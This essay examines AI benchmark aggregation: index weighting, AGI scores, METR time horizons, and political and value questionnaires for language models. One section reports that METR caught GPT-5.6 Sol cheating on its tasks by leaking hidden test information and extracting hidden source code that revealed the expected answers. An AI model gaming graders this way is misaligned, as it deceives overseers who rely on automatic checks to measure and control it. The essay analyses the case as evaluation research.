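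The scores fell by different amounts, so the rankings changed too. On version 4.1.1, Astra was level with Sol, five points behind Fable 5.1, and also behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. On version 4.3, it was six points ahead of Sol, level with Fable 5.1, and five points ahead of Muse Spark 1.3.

Version 5 followed in October 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave knowledge work, coding, science and general questions a weight of 25% each. It also raised the share of tests with private questions or answers to 60%, to make the index harder to game. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Fable 5.1, which had been level with Astra, was outside the top three.

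When Astra came out, Artificial Analysis named four tests on which the model had done worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. They covered professional tasks (GDPval-AA), customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. Artificial Analysis had removed all four from the index by version 5, so the total no longer counts the areas where Astra was known to be weaker. Artificial Analysis had been planning version 5 for months, and nothing suggests that it removed the tests to favour Astra.

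The revision also widened the gap between the leader and the best "open weights" model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, from 3 points to 12. Much of the wider gap comes from which subjects the index now covers and how hard the questions are. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trails Opus 5.5 by the most on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard exam questions (31 points, with a weight of 10%), and Terminal-Bench-Science (25 points, with a weight of 15%). Together, these two tests account for about 7 of the 12 points. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, attributes the wider gap partly to private questions, which expose scores that developers had inflated by optimising for public ones. The results don't fit that explanation well, because neither HLE-Diamond nor Terminal-Bench-Science is among the private tests.

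Even the published weights don't fully determine how much a test counts. A test on which every model scores between 90% and 95% can move the total by only half a point if its weight is 10%. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a number based on head-to-head comparisons as in chess, which Artificial Analysis converts with

(Elo − 500)/2000

before applying the 15% weight. An advantage of 85 Elo points, which is about what Astra had over GPT-5.6 Sol, is therefore worth 0.6 points in the index. If the divisor were 1,000, it would be worth 1.3.

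Scores from different versions of the index can't be compared to measure progress. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reports that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 replaced its predecessor in January 2026. It climbed to 66 and then fell to 53 with version 4.3. Someone who plotted these scores could wrongly conclude that AI had got much worse twice in a year. Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time, using a method based on Epoch AI's.

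Even a single version of a model can get different scores depending on its reasoning effort. Opus 5.5 gets 35 at its lowest effort and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much per task. That 23-point difference is almost twice the gap between the leader and the best open model.

### The AGI score

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They took ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence and gave each a maximum of 10 points, with a total of 100% meaning AGI.

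| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

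Because psychologists drew up the list of abilities for people, nobody can easily drop an inconvenient one after seeing how a system performs. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* treats this as a strength of the score, but points out that the tests and weights were chosen later, specifically for AI. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains, Hendrycks and colleagues also left out six physical or sensory abilities, such as touch and smell, from the 16 broad abilities in one standard version of the theory. Leaving them out is reasonable for software, but if all 16 had counted equally and GPT-5 had scored zero on those six, its total would have been about 36%.

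The equal weights have drawn more criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% for speed and 0% for storing memories. It gets nine points for speed, but Reynolds doubts that something unable to retain anything new from one session to the next could be called generally intelligent. This problem arises in practice, since GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage.

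Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean itself, because it lets a strength in one area cancel out a failure in another. He considers a whole family of averages, called power means:

Mₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p gets smaller, low scores pull the result down more. Near p = 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and for very large negative values it approaches the lowest score. The table applies these averages to two invented profiles and to the ability scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5:

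| Average | (90, 10) | (50, 50) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (p = 1) | 50 | 50 | 27 | 57 |
| p = 0.5 | 40 | 50 | 15 | 49 |
| Geometric (p → 0) | 30 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmonic (p → −1) | 18 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest score | 10 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The two invented profiles tie on the arithmetic mean, but the uneven one loses on every other. For the real models, the choice of average also affects how much progress there seems to have been. The total doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-5 by the arithmetic mean, more than tripled at p = 0.5, and stayed at zero by the geometric mean, because neither model could store memories. Fourati averages over the range from harmonic to arithmetic and arrives at 24% for GPT-5. (He starts from an arithmetic total of 58%, a point higher than in the table by Hendrycks and colleagues.)

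The right average depends on whether one ability can substitute for another. Excellent hearing doesn't let a pilot fly without sight, so an arithmetic mean of the two would be absurd. Memory storage is less clear, because users can give a model its old notes or a searchable archive. Reynolds regards this as faking persistence, but it may be good enough for many jobs. If so, a geometric mean of zero would be too harsh. It would also have hidden the large improvement in mathematics and reasoning.

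### Diverse tests and unstable rankings

Designers of an index usually want varied tests, since ten versions of one test provide little more information than one does. But variety makes the weights matter more. Suppose one model scores 90 on the first test and 10 on the second, while another scores 50 on both. With weights of 60% and 40%, the first model gets 58 overall and ranks above the second, which gets 50. With the weights reversed, the first model gets 42 and ranks below it. If one model had been better on both tests, no choice of weights could have changed the order.

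In 2024 Zhang and Hardt treated multi-task benchmarks as elections, with tasks as the voters and models as the candidates. They measured how much the rankings of models differed from task to task, and how much the overall ranking shifted after changes that ought to be irrelevant. Across seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine ranks, they found that the overall ranking tended to be less stable when the task rankings differed more.

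When an index averages ranks, adding a weaker model can reverse the order of two others. Suppose the index covers five tasks and model A beats model B on three of them. A leads with an average rank of 1.4 to B's 1.6. Then someone adds model C, which comes last on those three tasks but finishes between B and A on the other two. A's average rank becomes 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads, even though neither model's answers have changed.

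Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result from economics, shows that no method of combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. When an index combines rankings, adding a model can change the order of the others. Averaging scores avoids this problem, but the result then depends on how the designer scales each test. Head-to-head ratings can also change as new competitors arrive, so Artificial Analysis freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating when the model joins the index.

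### What a total does better than a single test

Despite these problems, indices are clearly better than any single benchmark for some purposes. A single benchmark can distinguish models only over a limited range of capability. As Ho and colleagues point out, the original GPT and its successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. At the easy end, o1 and o3 would both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande. Epoch AI's index can place older models using easy benchmarks and newer models using hard ones, with the models in between linking the two.

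A long series of this kind can show trends. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67. They also checked the index against METR's time horizon, which is based on how long people take to do the tasks a model can complete. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data to test.

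Combining tests also reduces chance errors. If each of the nine tests in version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index had a standard error of 5 points, and the errors were independent, the index score would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. Errors that the tests share, such as those from a common harness, wouldn't shrink this way.

The gaps between the top models are often smaller than this. Opus 5.5 leads Astra by one point. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leader on Epoch AI's index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median time in first place was about seven weeks. This is good evidence that competition has become closer. But the ten best models in Ho and colleagues' data were within about 0.2 units of one another, or a little over four months of progress, so a slightly different set of benchmarks might have changed the leader in some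 of those weeks.

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a post on the same research, calls the work "just an early attempt" at stitching benchmarks together. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because so few models do well on them yet. Artificial Analysis warns that its index may not apply to every use and mainly covers English text, but describes it as more useful for comparing language models than any other existing method.

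### Publishing a profile

Instead of a total, evaluators can publish a profile, which gives a separate score for each ability. A total can hide a large change in one ability. At launch, Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, but its hallucination rate (how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should admit that it doesn't know) had fallen from 92% to 51%. That part of the test had a weight of only 4%, so the improvement added 1.6 points, and losses elsewhere offset it. A law firm might care more about this change than about everything else in the index.

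Readers of a profile can also apply their own weights. Moving the 15% weight of the coding test FrontierCode to Terminal-Bench-Science would raise Opus 5.5's score by about 2.0 points and Astra's by about 3.2, roughly enough to erase Opus 5.5's lead. Artificial Analysis has started to offer separate indices for particular professions, such as law and finance, each with its own weights. *AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026), a page from a gallery of language models, has a separate card for each version of the index, so a model without a version 5 total shows as missing instead of keeping its old number.

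Profiles have weaknesses too. Each entry rests on fewer questions than the total does. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks, so a score of 63% has a standard error of almost 6 points from the choice of tasks alone. The entries are also named aggregates. "Knowledge work" in version 5 combines three tests with weights of 15%, 5% and 5%, and readers can treat it as a fixed property of a system just as easily as they can "intelligence".

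A profile may also show no clear winner. Of the nine tests in version 5, Opus 5.5 leads three, Astra two, and four other models one each, so which model is best depends on the weights. It is often easier to compare a newer model with an older one. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities, and better on seven, so it can't score below GPT-4 under any set of weights or any of Fourati's averages.

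## METR's time horizon

Few people could say what a model with an index value of 58 can do. METR, the non-profit that had maintainers review SWE-bench patches, wanted a unit that anyone could understand and chose human working time. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In early 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours.

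METR's chart of these values became famous, though it covers only programming and AI research tasks. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that optimists took the chart as evidence that AGI was close, worriers took it as evidence of a coming catastrophe, and chief executives changed their strategies because AI might one day replace whole departments.

### From human times to a horizon

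*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, introduced the measure. In a blog post of the same name, METR (2025) explained that task length seemed a good yardstick because AI agents often have the skills for each step of a task but struggle to string many steps together.

The version of the task suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, which take a person anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can check the result.

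METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions as the AI agents, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If several people finish a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, so a task that took one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. METR ignores failed attempts, and if nobody has finished a task, it usually relies on an expert's estimate.

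The model then attempts each task several times, and every attempt either passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results:

success rate = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time humans take to do the task, and h and β are constants fitted separately for each model. The curve has the same form as the one used for Epoch AI's index, except that a task's difficulty comes from human times instead of AI scores. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. A larger β means the success rate falls faster as tasks get longer.

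Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The table applies this formula to a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an illustrative β of 0.6.

| Predicted success rate | Calculation | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 × 4^(1/0.6) | 121 hours |
| 50% | 12 × 1 | 12 hours |
| 80% | 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) | 1.2 hours |
| 90% | 12 × (1/9)^(1/0.6) | 18 minutes |
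| 98% | 12 × (1/49)^(1/0.6) | about 1 minute |

Someone who can accept only one failure in five, rather than one in two, is therefore limited to tasks a tenth as long. The top and bottom rows are extrapolations. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR doesn't publish horizons for very high success rates. In a note for METR in January 2026, Kwa estimated that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

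A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary from one task to another. METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### What people take it to mean

*MIT Technology Review* called METR's chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI", according to The Star. The journalist Derek Thompson reports that Sydney Von Arx, of METR's technical staff, told the magazine that people were reading too much into the chart in "a bunch of ways". Kwa wrote his note because he often saw such misreadings.

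The hours in a METR time horizon measure how long tasks take people, but they are commonly misread as the time an AI system can work alone. For example, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* described METR as testing "how long" systems can "autonomously handle" difficult tasks. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a model with a 12-hour horizon might finish a task that takes a person 12 hours in two or three. It might also run for days on another task and achieve nothing.

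People also take the horizon to be the length of job they can hand over to the model. A company that gave it 100 12-hour tasks similar to METR's should expect about 50 to fail and would have to find out which ones. Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. He adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation, because an AI that fails less often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take longer to sort out.

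The people METR timed also had no previous knowledge of the project, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who has maintained the code for years might do a "two-hour" task in much less time, so a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily replace two hours of that person's work.

Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. The doubling was in the length of software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, complained that social media posts had extended the result to tasks in general, a claim METR's paper doesn't make.

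This last misreading can lead to large errors. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a model with a 12-hour software horizon would have a horizon of 7 to 18 minutes for visual computer use. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. On other tasks, AI can be far ahead of people. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* notes that AI systems can quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read. A time horizon therefore describes how a model does on a particular type of task, and people who say that a model "has" a 12-hour horizon are treating it as a property of the model alone.

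The time a task takes humans may not be a good measure of its difficulty either. Inioluwa Deborah Raji told *MIT Technology Review* that a task isn't necessarily harder because it takes longer. In METR's suite, human time predicts a model's success well. But on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although better-paid jobs should usually take longer. Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why.

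### How much the 12 hours can move

In March 2026 METR tested how much its results depended on its own choices, mainly using Claude Opus 4.6. It had just corrected a mistake in its software, which had penalised steep curves and so made every fitted curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The table shows the corrected horizon for Opus 4.6 and how it changes under other assumptions.

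| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is odd because a model that never failed a short task would be better than Opus 4.6 but would get a lower 50% horizon. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when a model fails a few of them, the best fit is a flatter curve. That curve also falls more slowly on the long tasks and reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls by a quarter while the 80% horizon almost doubles.

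METR also tried about ten other kinds of curve. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The curve that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit gave every model the same slope and would put Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours.

About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. Leaving them out changed most models' horizons by 5 to 10%, but it took almost five hours off Opus 4.6's. Nearly all of that drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects Opus 4.6 is simply good at this type of task. If so, the drop shows how much the result can depend on a few tasks.

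The human times contain large errors too. METR calculated that 80% of individual completion times fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of 4. The tasks that appear longest are likely to be those whose lengths METR overestimated, which makes the best models look better than they are. To estimate this effect, METR added more random error to the times, recorded how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. It warns that the adjusted values are very uncertain.

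Most of these values are well inside the official 95% range for Opus 4.6, which *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that David Rein of METR insisted that people should take METR's warnings about noise literally. The range is so wide mainly because the suite has few long tasks, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest ones. To locate the point at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs the model to fail enough tasks.

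The official range reflects only how the result would vary with another sample of tasks and attempts, not with a different choice of people to time. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its peers. Kwa concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. If METR had timed people who worked twice as fast, the same models would all have horizons half as long.

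### GPT-5.6 Sol and cheating

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

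METR calculated Sol's 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

All three values come from the same attempts. More attempts would make each value more precise but wouldn't remove the differences between them. Those differences come from what METR counts as success, which is a choice about the construct being measured.

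When cheating counts as success, the score measures how well a model can get a pass from the grader by any means, rather than its ability to do 270 hours of software work. Getting a pass this way is a real capability, and it matters to anyone who relies on automatic checks to keep an AI system under control.

Under METR's usual rule, the result measures how often the model produces a legitimate solution, which depends on both capability and propensity. A model that could have solved a task honestly but took a shortcut gets the same zero as one that could not solve it. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the 11.3 hours may therefore understate what Sol can do. METR also thinks the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A stricter instruction might then raise the measured horizon without making the model more capable.

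Discarding the cheating attempts gives a fair estimate only if, without cheating, those attempts would have gone about as well as the rest. If Sol cheated mostly when it couldn't find an honest solution, the remaining attempts overstate its ability. Discarding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the range extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

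METR wrote that it didn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It still had to judge whether the model was dangerous, so it used other evidence. From benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. In this case METR used the trend to judge the model, because it couldn't trust the model's own result. (OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says that it changed none of its conclusions.)

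### Why METR trusts the trend more

Kwa defends the time horizon mainly by arguing that the speed of improvement matters more than the exact value for any one model. The original paper estimated that the horizon doubles about every seven months. Because horizons range from seconds to hours, even large errors in single values have little effect on this estimate.

The arithmetic supports him. METR's value for GPT-2, released in February 2019, is about 2 seconds. Its value for Opus 4.6, released seven years later, is 12 hours. That is 14.4 doublings, or one every 5.8 months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were only 6 hours, the doubling time would be 6.3 months. An error that changes every model's horizon by the same factor, such as slow human testers, doesn't affect the doubling time.

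This argument fails if the errors differ between old and new models. METR (2026) made it possible to test this in January, when it added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and changed 53.

| | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
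| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose, so recent progress looked faster. The doubling time since 2019 didn't change, but METR had reused the earliest models' old values instead of retesting them. The difference in the last row matters a lot to forecasts, because horizons grow about 10-fold in a year if they double every 109 days and about 17-fold if they double every 89.

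Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham raised another doubt about recent growth. METR has human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If its estimates for the others are consistently too high or too low, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, because only the newest models can do many of these tasks. How METR treats cheating could also distort the trend if newer models cheat more. For Sol, 11.3 and 270 hours differ by about 4.6 doublings, or 13 to 20 months of progress at the two recent rates on the new suite.

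In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) questions whether any such trend measures the growth of capability. He argues that a benchmark may show that one model is better than another but not how much better, because nobody has a scale on which each step is an equal gain in capability. This objection affects statements such as "AI is improving exponentially", because going from one-hour to two-hour tasks might take a much larger or smaller improvement in ability than going from two hours to four. It doesn't affect the claim that models can do longer and longer software tasks, since hours are equal units of time.

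Forecasters have still relied heavily on the trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January revision, said the recent pace suggested that AGI might be about three years away. Kwa is more cautious about such extrapolations. He notes that one influential forecasting model puts the arrival of an AI that can fully automate coding anywhere from 2028 to 2050, depending on a single assumption about how growth will accelerate, for which there is little data. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 literally, but concluded from the results that her January forecast of 24 hours by the end of 2026 had been much too low.

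### Longer tasks and real work

By May 2026 the suite had become too easy for the best models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A trend can't be more reliable than its newest points, so the defence based on the trend needed longer tasks.

METR released an update with such tasks in November. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also states that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, between the two recent doubling times on the previous suite.

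METR also tried tasks that require judgement and that computers can't grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at evaluation design, with METR rating newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" when those a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". But METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

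The best available check against real work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from the same week on how its researchers use AI agents. OpenAI estimated how often agents complete real research tasks on their own:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

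METR's formula can turn these percentages into rough horizons if we treat the two groups as tasks of 3 and 6 hours. The 50% horizon then rises from about 54 minutes in March to 2 hours 21 minutes in October, doubling every five months. That pace is similar to METR's long-run trend, though slower than its recent one. But if Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is about 40 hours, that level is 17 times the October figure for OpenAI's own work. These results fit fairly well with Kwa's preference for the trend over the level.

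It holds up less well at higher success rates. By the same calculation, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 17 minutes. These values are far shorter than the shortest tasks in OpenAI's table, so they are much less certain than the 50% horizons. But they agree with Naam's finding in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Agents at OpenAI seem to have become better at long tasks faster than they became reliable at short ones. If so, even the speed of progress depends on the success rate used to measure it.

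## Scores for values, politics and misbehaviour

METR's test result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended partly on how often the model cheated, which is a propensity. Other tests measure propensities on purpose. Researchers give models political questionnaires, make them choose between human lives, or stage situations in which they could do harm. People then take the scores to show what a model believes, wants or would do.

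Claims about a model's values, politics or tendency to misbehave need more evidence than claims about its capability. If a model proves a hard theorem once, without having seen the proof, it can prove it under those conditions, and 99 failed attempts wouldn't change that. But a model that agrees once that the rich pay too little tax might have disagreed if the statement had been worded differently. A propensity is a pattern over many situations, so an evaluator has to decide which situations count and then sample them. Suppose a model picks option A in 95% of runs with one wording and 20% with another. A thousand runs with the first wording would give a precise estimate for that wording, but not evidence of a standing preference for A.

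### Political questionnaires

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents can agree or disagree, strongly or not, but can't choose a neutral answer. A weighted sum of the answers places them between −10 and +10 on each of two axes, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian.

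*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 papers that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten of those papers used prompts that pushed the model to pick one of the test's four answers. Without that pressure, four of the ten models tested never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model gave one for only 76% of the propositions. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 95 included a statement that the model couldn't express an opinion, and 63 included arguments for both sides. The test has no option for recording neutrality, although neutrality is also a political position.

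Röttger and colleagues then forced the models to choose and varied the opening question. Two models complied often enough to get a position on the compass. The table shows the pairs of wordings they single out.

| Model | Wording | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | asks for its "perspective" | −3.6 | −5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | asks how it "perceives" the proposition | −6.0 | −3.5 |
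| GPT-3.5 | asks how it "perceives" the proposition | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | tells it to "state" its opinion | −3.2 | −4.4 |

Each model moved about three points, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's 2020 chart. Röttger and colleagues also describe GPT-3.5 as becoming 117% more left-leaning, but that percentage means little because the compass's zero point is arbitrary. However, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant with all ten wordings.

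In the last experiment, the models had to take a clear stance in free text, for example in a blog post. On about a third of the propositions, they mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. No proposition changed in the other direction. This looks more like a tendency to agree in one format and disagree in the other than a change of political views.

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, found similar problems in eight newer models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. They varied the wording, answer format, order of options and other conditions in 300 combinations, across 14 languages. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average. Changing the language often moved a model's score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, though it rarely changed the left-to-right order of the political roles assigned to the model.

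Debevc and colleagues also worked out the test's hidden scoring rule by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website. Only 18 propositions affect the economic axis, compared with 43 for the social one, but each economic answer counts for more. Random answers therefore produce a variance of 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis. A model that answered at random would typically land about two points from the economic centre in a single run. GPT-3.5's economic score of −1.5 with one wording is within that range, although random answers would be very unlikely to put it on the left with all ten wordings.

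Averaging over many runs creates the opposite problem. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, and the researchers rotate the options, its average position is the exact centre of the compass, where a thoughtful moderate would also land. The smallest models in the study were close to the centre whatever political role the prompt assigned them, so Debevc and colleagues warn against calling them centrist.

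Evaluators often try to make a model's answers repeatable by setting its sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Debevc and colleagues found that the model then stops varying between runs of the same prompt, but small changes to the prompt make a bigger difference to its answers. An evaluator who used one prompt at zero temperature would get the same coordinates every time and might take them for a stable property of the model.

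Some political results are more stable. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), models voted on real parliamentary motions. Smaller models sometimes changed their vote when the researchers rephrased the prompt, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini rarely did, and the overall ideological pattern stayed the same. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers nine models and 24 issues, changing the prompt's language shifted the models' stances more than any other method. But on two issues, one of them the blockade of Qatar, no prompt changed the models' stances. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the compass test by citing David Rozado's finding that models lean the same way on several questionnaires.

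There is fairly good evidence that many models lean left and libertarian on questionnaires, but much weaker evidence for any model's exact position. Even the general lean may not carry over to other tasks. Debevc and colleagues assigned models political roles and had them detect hate speech. The roles made a modest difference, less than the model's size or the group the speech was about did.

### Cultural values

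Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether models have stable cultural values. They put 180 international survey questions to five leading models and changed only the presentation, for instance by listing the answers in reverse order or asking for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, countries' average answers have a standard deviation of 0.114, and changing the presentation often shifted a model's answers by more than that. Reversing the options could therefore change which country a model appears to match.

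They also had the models judge pairs of job application letters, rewritten to express opposite cultural values such as individualism and collectivism. When the models had to explain their reasoning first, their ratings changed significantly on three of the six value dimensions.

Their third experiment tested whether a few dimensions of culture can predict the rest. Predictions from only one or two dimensions were close to random guessing for both models and human countries, so the result isn't evidence that models are less coherent than people. But it does mean that testing one or two values can't establish that a model "is aligned with" a culture.

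### Fitting a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reached the very different conclusion that large models have coherent value systems. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

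To summarise the choices, they used a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, the critic of g, had developed in the 1920s. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The formula predicts that the model will choose A over B 84% of the time, B over C 84% of the time, and A over C 98% of the time. Researchers can fit the utilities to some of the choices and check whether they predict the others. If the choices went in circles, no set of utilities would predict them well.

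Mazeika and colleagues found that the predictions improved as models became larger. They also looked for cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. The utilities stayed similar when the researchers translated the questions, added typos, changed the labels or put pages of unrelated code before the questions.

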